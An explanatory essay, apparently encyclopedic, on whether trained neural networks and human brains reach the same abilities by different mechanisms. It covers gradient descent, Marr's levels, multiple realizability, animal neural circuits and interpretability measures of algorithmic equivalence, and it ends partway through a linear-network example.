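# Whether Machine Learning Systems Can Match Human Abilities by Different Means

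## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers set up an automatic procedure that adjusts a program until it does well, instead of writing out the rules it should follow. The most capable machine learning systems are neural networks. They hold conversations, recognise faces, translate, write software and play chess, in many cases as well as skilled people or better. Natural selection and learning shaped human brains to do these things too, also without anyone writing out the rules.

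A machine learning system that matches a human ability does not necessarily work like a human brain inside. According to one argument, it probably doesn't, and the difference helps to explain why people find trained systems so hard to understand. On a rival view, hard tasks have few good solutions, so brains and machines that succeed at them will end up resembling each other. The dispute draws on philosophy of mind, neuroscience and computer science. Here, an *ability* is reliable success at a stated range of tasks under stated conditions, such as adding any two three-digit numbers within a minute. A *mechanism* is the internal parts, states and steps that cause a system's output. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both have the ability to add, even though their mechanisms differ.

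### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network consists of many small calculating units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight* (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum and passes the result to other units. Engineers usually arrange the units in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the output.

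Artificial neural networks began as a model of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as switches that either fire or do not, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by changing its weights. These networks have never closely resembled the brain. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

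Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. To improve them, the training procedure needs a score. Usually this is a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output was, so that lower is better. Take the smallest possible case: one unit with one input and one weight $w$, whose output is simply $w$ times the input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the weight starts at 0.5. The output is 1, which is off by 2. If the loss $L$ is the square of the error, it stands at 4. Now nudge the weight up to 0.51. The output becomes 1.02 and the loss drops to about 3.92. A rise of 0.01 in the weight has lowered the loss by about 0.08, which is a slope of roughly −8. The procedure moves the weight in the downhill direction, by the slope times a small number (the *learning rate*, here 0.05):

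$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.05 \times \frac{dL}{dw} = 0.5 - 0.05 \times (-8) = 0.9$$

The output is now 1.8 and the loss is 1.44. Another step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52, and further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the output is 3 and the loss is zero.

This method is called gradient descent. A large network has billions of weights, and nudging them one at a time would take far too long, so engineers use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate the slope for every weight in one pass. Each step then shifts all the weights slightly, and training consists of a very large number of these steps on different examples.

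*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes two networks of realistic size. FaceNet, which recognises faces, has 22 layers and 140 million adjustable numbers. Its loss falls when it gives similar outputs for two photographs of the same person and different outputs for photographs of different people. Its best results came from training on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. GPT-2, an early language model, has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 40 gigabytes of text to predict what comes next. Neither loss specifies facial features or grammatical rules. Other systems learn from a reward instead. The network acts, for example by making a move in a game, and training makes rewarded actions more likely.

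All of these are cases of *outcome optimisation*, which means repeatedly changing a system to improve a score on its results, without specifying how it should produce them. Engineers do choose the number of layers and which units connect to which, and for image networks they borrowed part of the wiring plan from what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. But the optimisation sets the weights, which hold what the network has learned.

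### Evolution and learning as selection by results

Natural selection also works on results. A mouse that notices a hawk in time leaves more young than one that does not, regardless of how its nervous system turns sight into movement. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which changes the genome over generations, with number of offspring as the reward. The inner loop is learning, which changes the connections between neurons within one lifetime. Hasson and colleagues group evolution, brains and trained networks together because each fits itself to the world by brute force, without needing an explicit model of the underlying rules.

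The comparison breaks down in several places, and the breaks are the main reason to expect different mechanisms.

The size of the genome is the clearest example of a constraint that evolution faces and gradient descent does not. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most about a gigabyte. The brain has around $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections. Specifying the target of one connection among $10^{11}$ candidates takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. By Zador's estimate, the genome is too small for that by a factor of around a million. Evolution therefore cannot set connections one by one in a brain of this size and can only select rules for growing them. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight each time the network sees a new batch of text, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) point out in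 *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports experiments consistent with this, in which forcing a network's wiring through a small artificial genome guided it towards simple circuit patterns that it could reuse.

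Animals also learn within their lifetimes, but they start with what evolution has wired in. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. A network that starts from random weights has to get from training what an animal gets from both evolution and its own learning, which is why Zador suggests that "supervised learning", the standard name for training on labelled examples, could as well be "supervised evolution". The amount of data differs too. Researchers trained one system that answers questions about pictures on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to hear as many answers. A network's training all accumulates in one set of weights, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* bases much of its case against the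 comparison on this loss.

A brain also has to run on little power, and it uses about 20 watts. Engineers who want a larger network can buy more chips. Quanta Magazine reports that specialists disagree on how to compare the energy use of brains and networks, since it is unclear whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count as the brain's training.

The most important complication for language models is that they learn from text people wrote, which makes their outputs more like human outputs. Hasson and colleagues observe that even a network trained only to predict text takes its target from human behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think the model's mechanism need not become more human-like as well, since a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

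One critique of their book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to animal breeding instead. The correction is fair because a breeder, like an engineer but unlike nature, has a goal in mind. But it does little to weaken the argument here, since someone who breeds dogs for herding also selects them by results, without inspecting their neurons.

### Marr's three levels

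Whether two systems do something "by different means" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. The usual levels come from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. He distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries the procedure out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. It also repeats Marr's example of a cash register, where the problem to be solved is addition because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in.

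| Level | What it asks | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Addition | Predicting the next piece of text |
| Algorithmic | What procedure does it follow, and what representations does it use? | Adding column by column and carrying, for example | Whatever procedures training found |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry this out? | Gears or transistors | Units and weights, running on chips |

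A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity with which a system encodes an input or a concept. For a trained network, the top row of the table is easy to fill in because engineers wrote the training objective themselves. They do not know the middle row, the procedure the network uses, whereas somebody chose the procedure for a cash register.

The claim worth arguing about is that brains and networks differ at the algorithmic level, in procedure and representation. Nobody disputes that they differ in material, so if "different means" meant only that, the first conclusion would be true but not very interesting.

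Marr's scheme does not automatically answer that question. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which uses an earlier version with four levels, holds that the problem fixes the nature of the computation, the available hardware governs which mechanisms carry it out, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. Brains and networks can share a problem but have different hardware. The shared problem favors similar algorithms while the difference in hardware favors different ones, and only evidence can show which influence is stronger.

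Such evidence is hard to get from success alone. In a classic experiment that Marr (1982) discusses in *Vision*, people judged whether two pictured objects differed only by a rotation or by a reflection as well. The time they took rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning one of them in the mind, step by step. A count of right answers would not have shown this pattern. Even reaction times leave room for doubt, and Marr called the interpretation of these results controversial. More recently, neural networks have weakened other evidence of this type. Psychologists had taken certain patterns in human behaviour as signs that people think by manipulating symbols according to rules, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains that networks with no such rules built in now show similar behaviour.

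### The argument in numbered steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training and evolution select systems by their results, not by their inner workings.
2. The tasks on which they select overlap, so they select some of the same abilities.
3. An ability can have more than one mechanism.
4. Training and evolution begin from different starting points, use different materials and search in different ways, so the mechanisms they find will probably differ.

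*First conclusion:* trained models and people can have similar abilities by different means.

5. People understand a system either because they designed it or because they assume it works as they do.

*Second conclusion:* trained models are opaque. That is, people lack a usable explanation of why these systems produce their outputs. (Opacity comes in several kinds, and the argument does not deliver all of them.)

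The first premise, selection by results, comes close to describing gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares give a strong version of it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, where they argue that training tends to favour whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away, regardless of what the programmers had in mind. But engineers choose the architecture and the data, and both limit which mechanisms training can reach.

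The tasks that people and machine learning systems perform overlap only partly. A language model is trained to predict text, and counting matters only so far as it helps with prediction. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. They attribute the difference to 30 appearing more often in ordinary writing. A model and a person may therefore share the ability to count under a loose definition but not under a strict one, and much of the argument's plausibility depends on how strictly one defines the ability.

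Philosophers call the third premise multiple realizability, the thesis that different kinds of mechanism can produce the same capacity. Together with selection by results and overlapping tasks, it supports only the claim that trained models *could* match people by different means. The argument needs the fourth premise to show that they probably do, and opponents dispute that premise most. They appeal to contravariance, the principle that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are.

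Zador defends a version of this. He argues that people want machines to have a specifically human intelligence, not a general one, and that it matches human capacities so closely that only a machine with a brain-like structure could supply it. In 2019 he ranked neural networks below a four-year-old child in language, reasoning and common sense. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and in much of reasoning, using the transformer, a network design that The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes as surprisingly powerful and un-brain-like, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Either transformers have learned brain-like procedures despite their design, or a wider range of mechanisms can produce human abilities than Zador supposed. Examining the design cannot settle which is true, because the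 procedures a transformer learns are in its weights.

The premise about understanding often holds in everyday life. People understand a watch because a watchmaker worked out what each wheel was for, and they predict what a stranger will do by imagining what they would do themselves. Trained networks mostly can't be understood through their designers, since Ku and colleagues write that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand. People can still imagine themselves in the network's place, but this is risky. In *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the habit of treating the only known example of something as the only way it can work, so that someone who had seen only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed when cut.

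However, the premise is false as an exhaustive list of ways to understand something. Physiologists came to understand the kidney by dissecting it and running experiments, not by designing one or imagining being one. Researchers can study neural networks in the same slow way, so the second conclusion needs to be weakened to say that two shortcuts to understanding them fail and the remaining method takes work.

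### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, then doing research with the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave an early and vivid version of the first conclusion in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He was writing about a different question, how soon AI might transform the world. He argued against a common reason for thinking this is far off, which is that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient while artificial networks are not, so a great deal must still be missing.

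Kokotajlo replies that the brain would be intricate even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for human-level intelligence. A brain that large would need ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth even harder, so selection favoured packing the same abilities into less tissue with clever, specialised parts. Evolution could not easily lengthen childhood to supply more experience, because animals would have had more chances to die before adulthood, so it built in instincts. Such refinements were easy for evolution to find because it was already searching over millions of individuals for millions of generations. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability and may instead keep the animal's behaviour directed at reproduction. He concludes that the brain's intricacy is "almost zero evidence" that building transformative AI will be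 difficult.

Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the late nineteenth century people did not know how buzzards soared without flapping, and some guessed that the birds drew a mysterious lifting essence from the air. Inventors achieved powered flight anyway. A graph of figures collected by Kokotajlo's assistant shows the power-to-weight ratio of engines climbing over the decades, with the first planes appearing at about the time it reached that of bird muscle. Planes did not need to flap, soar or use energy as efficiently as birds. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who points to a property of the brain that machines lack must also show that machines need it, and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough size and training time. He sketches such a case for data efficiency, the human ability to learn from few examples, and calls it a good argument, though he does not yet accept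 it.

Kokotajlo calls the flight precedent weak evidence and asks for a study of other inventions that have a counterpart in nature, to see whether flight was typical. To show that a strong enough engine makes clever design unnecessary, he imagined a crude craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not help, and said the mistake made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that important insights are still missing.

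The analogy shows that a natural system's complexity is poor evidence that an artificial one must share it, but not that any particular artificial system works differently. The optimist in Kokotajlo's essay starts from the premise that brains are giant neural networks, and his argument is compatible with trained networks and brains running similar procedures and differing only in biological detail.

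Birds and planes also have the same ability only if it is described loosely. A plane is faster than a bird and carries more, but Zador points out that it cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree onto a mouse. A machine with propellers can fly, but one that also had to catch the fish and the mouse might have to look much more like a bird. Even in plain flight, birds and planes use partly the same means, since both stay up by moving a wing through air. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the bird comparison in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, and they grant in a footnote that a bird can still teach a person something about aerodynamics.

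And the analogy doesn't support the second conclusion. Planes work differently from birds, yet engineers understand planes well because they designed them. In Kokotajlo's account, the bird is the puzzling one, and it came out of a blind search. People make trained networks, as they make planes, but a search sets the networks' weights, and in that respect the networks are more like birds.

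## When two mechanisms count as different

Birds and planes both have wings, but only birds flap them. Whether they fly by different means depends on whether the similarity or the difference matters more. The same problem arises when comparing brains with neural networks. Philosophers have debated it since the 1960s, at first using pain as their example.

### Octopuses and shell money

When Hilary Putnam wrote *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam pointed out that if pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, that state must occur in every creature that is in pain and in none that isn't, whether mammal, reptile or octopus. The theory makes the same kind of claim about every other mental state, so one counterexample would defeat it. Putnam thought one would almost certainly turn up.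 For instance, hunger might well have a different chemical basis in an octopus than in a mammal.

He admitted that he might be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but ended up almost identical in structure, so separate evolution might also produce the same pain state everywhere.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to whole sciences. Gresham's law in economics (bad money drives out good) is about payments, and people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. These have nothing in common that a law of physics could describe, yet the economic law, if true, holds for all of them. Fodor suspected that the same is true of psychology, and that nervous systems reach one psychological end by many neurological means.

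This is the thesis of multiple realizability, which supports the argument about machines less than its fame suggests. Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional* state, defined by its role in linking inputs, other states and behaviour, whatever it consists of. He wrote that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. So his octopus and his mammal differ in material but share something close to a procedure. A neural network that differed from a brain only in this way would be running the brain's procedure on chips. The argument about trained models needs a stronger claim, which Putnam made later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued in 1988 that two systems can share a mental state even when they are in different computational states.

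### The level-of-description problem

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997, expanded 1999) argued that Putnam's side compares minds by a loose standard and brains by a strict one. An octopus and a person count as sharing hunger because both look for food, regardless of what they look for or how, but their brains count as different because of fine detail. If the strict standard applied to both minds and brains, octopus hunger would no longer be the same state as human hunger. If the loose standard applied to both, the brains would match too, since neuroscientists regularly identify the same areas in different species. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the cortex drew on 55 species, and much of what researchers believe about human vision comes from macaques.

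The objection, taken to its limit, threatens all talk of different mechanisms. A coarse enough description gives every system with a given ability the same mechanism, which is to take in a question and give out the answer, while a fine enough description distinguishes even two calculators from the same production line. Whether two mechanisms count as the same can also change more than once as the description gets finer. The brains of flies, sea slugs and mice look very different, but John Bickle argued that the same chain of molecules turns short-term into long-term memory in all of them. Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins in that chain vary between species.

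Lawrence Shapiro framed the problem as a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with his example of corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to the pulling. But if two devices differ in ways that do matter to the job, Shapiro argued, they belong to different kinds, and any laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

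Shapiro and Thomas Polger later set conditions for a genuine case of multiple realization, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* lays out. Two things must belong to one kind in one science and to different kinds in another. The features that separate them in the second science must be among those that unite them in the first, and they must differ by more than the ordinary variation within the kind. In short, the two must be "differently the same". Few candidates meet these conditions. Experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. This looks like one ability with two mechanisms, but the ferrets saw worse than normal ones, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the ability is the same. Their conditions are not easy to apply. By the encyclopedia's account, Polger and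 Shapiro decided in 2012 that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects do not qualify, and in 2016 that they do.

Shapiro's charge of dullness is the easiest part to answer, because Gresham's law is not dull and neither is much of psychology. Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of an American who sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be 1, and the prediction holds however the caller learned the number and whichever muscles they use to dial it.

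*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that the brain areas they compare are homologous, meaning that the species inherited them from a common ancestor, so we should expect them to be similar. The informative cases are traits that evolved more than once, because selection had a chance to find a second mechanism. A trained network inherited no circuits from any animal, so it is a better test of multiple realizability than a macaque's brain.

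Bechtel and Mundale themselves give the most useful reply, which is that the right degree of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison. Once the purpose is fixed, the question has an answer. Here the purpose is to find out whether people can understand a trained network by assuming that it works as they do, so the level to compare is procedure.

### Telling procedures apart

The material a system is made of can limit which procedures it can run. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, separate details that merely *serve* an algorithm from details that *constrain* it. A chip needs the impurities in its silicon, but they don't limit which algorithms it can run, whereas a small memory rules some out. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that most of the brain's biology serves its algorithms and that most of the constraints come from a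 few facts, such as that neurons use energy and cannot fire at a negative rate, but they say this thesis is far from substantiated.

Procedures themselves are easiest to compare in arithmetic. One way to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 is to go through them in order, which takes 99 additions. Another is to use the formula

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}, \qquad \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5050.$$

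Someone who sees only the answer 5,050 cannot tell which procedure produced it. Other evidence can.

| | Adding one by one | Using the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Work for $n = 100$ | 99 additions | An addition, a multiplication and a halving |
| Work for $n = 1000$ | 999 additions | The same three operations |
| A typical slip | Skipping 37 gives 5,013 | Forgetting to halve gives 10,100 |
| Someone adds 7 to the intermediate result | 5,057 | 5,053.5 |
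| Someone deletes 37 from the list | Still gives the right sum | The formula no longer applies |

These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. The useful measure of speed is how the time grows as the list gets longer, since on a single problem a very quick adder could beat a slow user of the formula. Errors can also mislead, because an adder who stops one number early gets 4,950, and so does someone who misremembers the formula as $n(n-1)/2$. Interfering with the intermediate steps gives stronger evidence. An extra 7 added to a running total raises the final answer by 7, but an extra 7 added before the halving in the formula raises it by only 3.5.

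The example also shows that whether two mechanisms count as different depends on the level of description. Suppose a third person adds from 100 downwards. Halfway through, this person's running total is 3,775, while the person counting upwards has 1,275. Described in detail, these are two procedures. But an extra 7 in the list changes both answers to 5,057, and both people slow down in the same way on longer lists, so for most purposes they are doing the same thing. If one works on paper and the other on an abacus, spilled water will affect them differently, but that shows only a difference in material.

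This suggests a usable test. We choose a level of description, such as running totals rather than beads or ink, then intervene by changing an input or an internal state at that level and observe the result. *Two mechanisms differ at that level when they respond differently to the same interventions.* One clear difference in response establishes that the mechanisms differ, but if they have agreed on every intervention so far, the next could still reveal a difference. The test also requires a way to match the states of one system to those of the other, which is easy with running totals but is the main difficulty with neural networks.

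A very small neural network can illustrate the test. In a task from Devon Jarvis and colleagues, which Whittington and Dorrell discuss, a network sorts four points into two classes. On the first two coordinates, the points sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. A third coordinate does separate them, by a gap whose size the experimenter sets. With a large gap, the network learns to use the third coordinate and represents the four points in two units. With a small gap, it learns a separate unit for each point. Both versions sort the points correctly. If someone set the third coordinate to zero, the first network would lose the only information it uses to tell the classes apart, while the second should perform much as before.

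### Owls, electric fish and crabs

Biologists have found several abilities that look alike from the outside but depend on different circuits. The differences are not all at the same level in Marr's framework.

A sound from the left reaches the left ear less than a thousandth of a second before the right ear, and many animals use this delay to locate the source. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain could measure it. In his model, nerve fibres of graded length carry signals from the two ears to a row of cells, each of which fires most when both signals arrive together. This happens when the difference in fibre length offsets the delay between the ears, so each cell responds most to one particular delay. The position of the most active cell then indicates the sound's direction. Carr and Konishi (1990), in *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the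 brain stem of the barn owl*, found fibres and cells that fit this design.

Small mammals seem to use a different mechanism. *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer, 2001) reports that many cells in guinea pigs respond most to delays longer than the animal's head can produce. No natural sound would bring these cells to their peak, so they are little use as a map. But their firing changes steeply as a sound moves past the midline, so the animal could find the direction by comparing the total activity on the two sides of its brain. *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding* (Brand and colleagues, 2002) reports that blocking inhibitory signals in gerbils moved the cells' preferred delays towards zero. This supports the idea that the circuits differ, because in Jeffress's design the length of the fibres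 sets the preferred delay, and blocking inhibition should not change it.

If this is right, owls and gerbils differ at the algorithmic level, in how they represent direction and how they read it out. But researchers still disagree about how much inhibition contributes to the preferred delays in mammals, and about whether later parts of the mammalian brain compare two totals or use the whole pattern of activity. In *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated that the best code depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound. If so, both animals could be following one principle under different conditions.

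The electric fish are almost the reverse case. *Eigenmannia*, from South America, and *Gymnarchus*, from Africa, belong to families that evolved their electric organs independently. Each surrounds itself with a weak electric field that oscillates hundreds of times a second, and it detects objects by how they distort the field. A neighbour with nearly the same frequency jams this sense, so the fish shifts its own frequency away. To shift in the right direction, it has to tell whether the neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

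Kawasaki (1993), in *Independently evolved jamming avoidance responses employ identical computational algorithms*, showed that *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia* avoid jamming in the same way, by combining changes in the strength of the mixed signal with differences in its timing between parts of the body. Neither fish compares the incoming signal with its internal pacemaker, though that would be the obvious solution. When experimenters replace a fish's own discharge with an artificial one, the fish responds to the artificial frequency and ignores its pacemaker. However, the two fish compare timing in different parts of the brain, *Eigenmannia* in the midbrain and *Gymnarchus* in the hindbrain.

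Interventions on the signals give the same results in both fish, but damage to the midbrain should give different results. Biologists do not seriously dispute that the procedure is the same and the difference lies below it. Marr's three levels have no obvious place for "the same steps in a differently arranged set of parts". Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, restores computational architecture, a level between algorithm and hardware that Marr left out of his later scheme. The difference between the fish belongs at that level. The case also shows that separate evolution can produce the same procedure twice.

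Even within a species, crabs and lobsters vary in the small group of neurons that drives part of the stomach. These neurons produce a rhythm that repeats about once a second, with three kinds of cell firing in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different cell properties and connection strengths. About 2% produced a rhythm like the real one, and their settings differed widely. A weak connection in one place could make up for a strong current in another.

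Heat is a good intervention because it affects every part of the circuit at once. Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the circuits of crabs in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*. The cells' firing order and relative timing hardly changed from 7 to 23°C. Above that, timing varied more from animal to animal, and the rhythm broke down at extreme temperatures. Circuits that look the same under ordinary conditions can therefore behave differently under stress.

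The difference here is at the level of implementation. The physiology is well established, but philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to a second mechanism or to one mechanism with different settings. Aizawa counts such compensating differences as multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro's conditions would probably exclude many of these cases, and Mazviita Chirimuuta takes this as a sign that the conditions miss something about how living systems keep working. The crabs offer little evidence either way about whether people and networks follow different procedures, because the wiring and the order of firing stay the same.

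### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine to show that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. Suppose a judge converses with it for an hour by typing. The machine's makers have already listed every sensible conversation of that length. After each of the judge's remarks, the machine looks up a conversation that begins exactly as this one has and types the next line. It converses as well as a person, but its makers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concluded that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

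The machine is a hard case because its list contains a good answer to anything the judge types within the hour, so changing the input cannot distinguish it from a person. Telling them apart requires changing something inside. If someone alters one entry in the list, the machine will give an odd reply after one exact sequence of remarks and behave normally otherwise, whereas a person who comes to believe that the trains are on strike will reply differently in all sorts of conversations.

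Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a list. Suppose the judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The list then needs replies for $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ different histories, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew this and replied that the machine only had to be conceivable. That is a fair reply against the idea he was attacking, that intelligence *means* a capacity for certain behaviour.

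Block's machine shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee a particular mechanism. That is not enough for a claim about trained models, because it does not show that selection could produce such different mechanisms in systems that fit inside a skull or a data centre. Any real system that converses for an hour has to generate most of its replies from something far more compact than a list. This requirement rules out a vast number of conceivable mechanisms, though it leaves open how many remain. The limit is much weaker for small tasks. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and would fit easily on a phone, so a system could realistically do arithmetic of that size by looking up the answer instead of working it out.

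### Defining sameness for neural networks

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain trained models from their internal activity and weights, have begun to need an exact definition of "the same algorithm". If a small model and a large one solve a task in the same way, researchers need to study only the small one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a definition that can be applied without first knowing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva define an *interpretation* as a human-readable account of how a network does a task, at a fixed level of description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

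Nobody can check every network, so researchers estimate the answer. To compare networks A and B, they first alter parts of A that play no role in the task, which gives a variant with the same interpretation. They then measure how similar A's representations are to the variant's and to B's, by how well a linear formula converts one set into the other. If A and B work differently, A should nearly always resemble its variant more than it resembles B. If they work the same way, this should happen only about half the time. Repeating the comparison with B and a variant of B gives a score from 0, for networks that are easy to tell apart, to 1, for networks the method cannot distinguish.

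Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they already knew. The networks' task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so accuracy could not distinguish the procedures, but the score could. It was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and fell to 0.01 between the sorting procedures and the duplicate-finding ones. A graded score suits the problem of levels because two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting are.

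They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had analyzed models by hand and found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit, while models in the Pythia family use another. The score matched this finding, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and nobody yet knows why.

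A proof in the same work shows that Bechtel and Mundale's complaint is partly right. Any two networks that give the same outputs on a task are the same at the level of description that mentions only input and output. There is also always a third network that runs both side by side and averages their answers, so that each of the two is a correct description of it. And if each network has at least one idle part, a mathematical relabelling can match all the states of one with those of the other by putting everything that differs into the idle parts. Without a fixed level of description and limits on relabelling, any two networks with the same outputs therefore count as running the same algorithm.

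With those limits in place, Sun and Toneva prove that representations carry real information about procedure. If $\varepsilon$ is the distance between two interpretations and $d$ the measured distance between the networks' representations, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d - s}{\ell + 1}.$$

Here $s$ is an allowance for differences in output and for representations that track the output imperfectly, and $\ell$ measures how sharply representations can change when the circuit changes slightly. Representations that differ by much more than $s$ therefore imply different interpretations. Similar representations imply similar interpretations only when each interpretation is specific enough that few circuits fit it. A vague interpretation such as "it works out the grammar" fits many circuits.

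## Why selecting for results leaves the mechanism open

More than one mechanism can produce the results that selection rewards, a situation called *underdetermination*. In neural networks this can be shown directly, by writing down two networks with different weights and checking that their outputs agree. Many such pairs differ only in how they represent the same procedure, so showing that an ability can have more than one mechanism requires pairs that use different procedures.

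### Different weights, same procedure

Most modern networks contain units that apply a simple rule called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose one unit doubles its input $x$, applies ReLU and triples the result. Another multiplies the input by six, applies ReLU and leaves the result alone. Then

$$3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 1 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$$

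for every $x$. An input of 1 gives 6 both times, and an input of −1 gives 0 both times. The same trade works with any positive factor and at every unit, so each ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of networks with identical outputs.

The order of the units in a layer makes no difference to the output either. Any two can swap places if they keep their connections, so a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes other changes that preserve the output, such as adding a unit whose output has no effect on later layers, or replacing a unit with two copies that each have half the influence.

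These differences do not amount to different procedures. Adding 1 to the value after the ReLU raises the output by 3 in the unit with weights 2 and 3, but by only 1 in the unit with weights 6 and 1. The responses differ because the second unit holds the same quantity on a scale three times as large, like a length in feet instead of yards. Adding 3 to its value therefore has the same effect as adding 1 to the first unit's value. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes such differences by rescaling each unit's incoming weights to a standard size and moving the leftover factor into the next layer. The huge number of weight settings that fit a task is thus poor evidence that there are equally many mechanisms.

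### Different representations, same output

Braun and colleagues study a less trivial kind of freedom. They start with linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear rule, because the mathematics of these networks has exact solutions. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$, which gives the activity of the hidden layer (the layer between input and output), and then multiplies that activity by a second table $W_2$. The score depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Now take any invertible table $G$, meaning one whose effect another table, $G^{-1}$, can undo. Then

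$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1) = W_2W_1.$$

The new network has different weights and different hidden activity, but the same output for every input.

Take a network that adds two numbers. A "late adder" copies both numbers into its hidden layer and sums them at the output, so for 3 and 4 its hidden activity is (3, 4) and its output is 7. Applying

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns it into an "early adder". The hidden activity is now (7, 4), and the output layer just reads off the 7 and ignores the 4.

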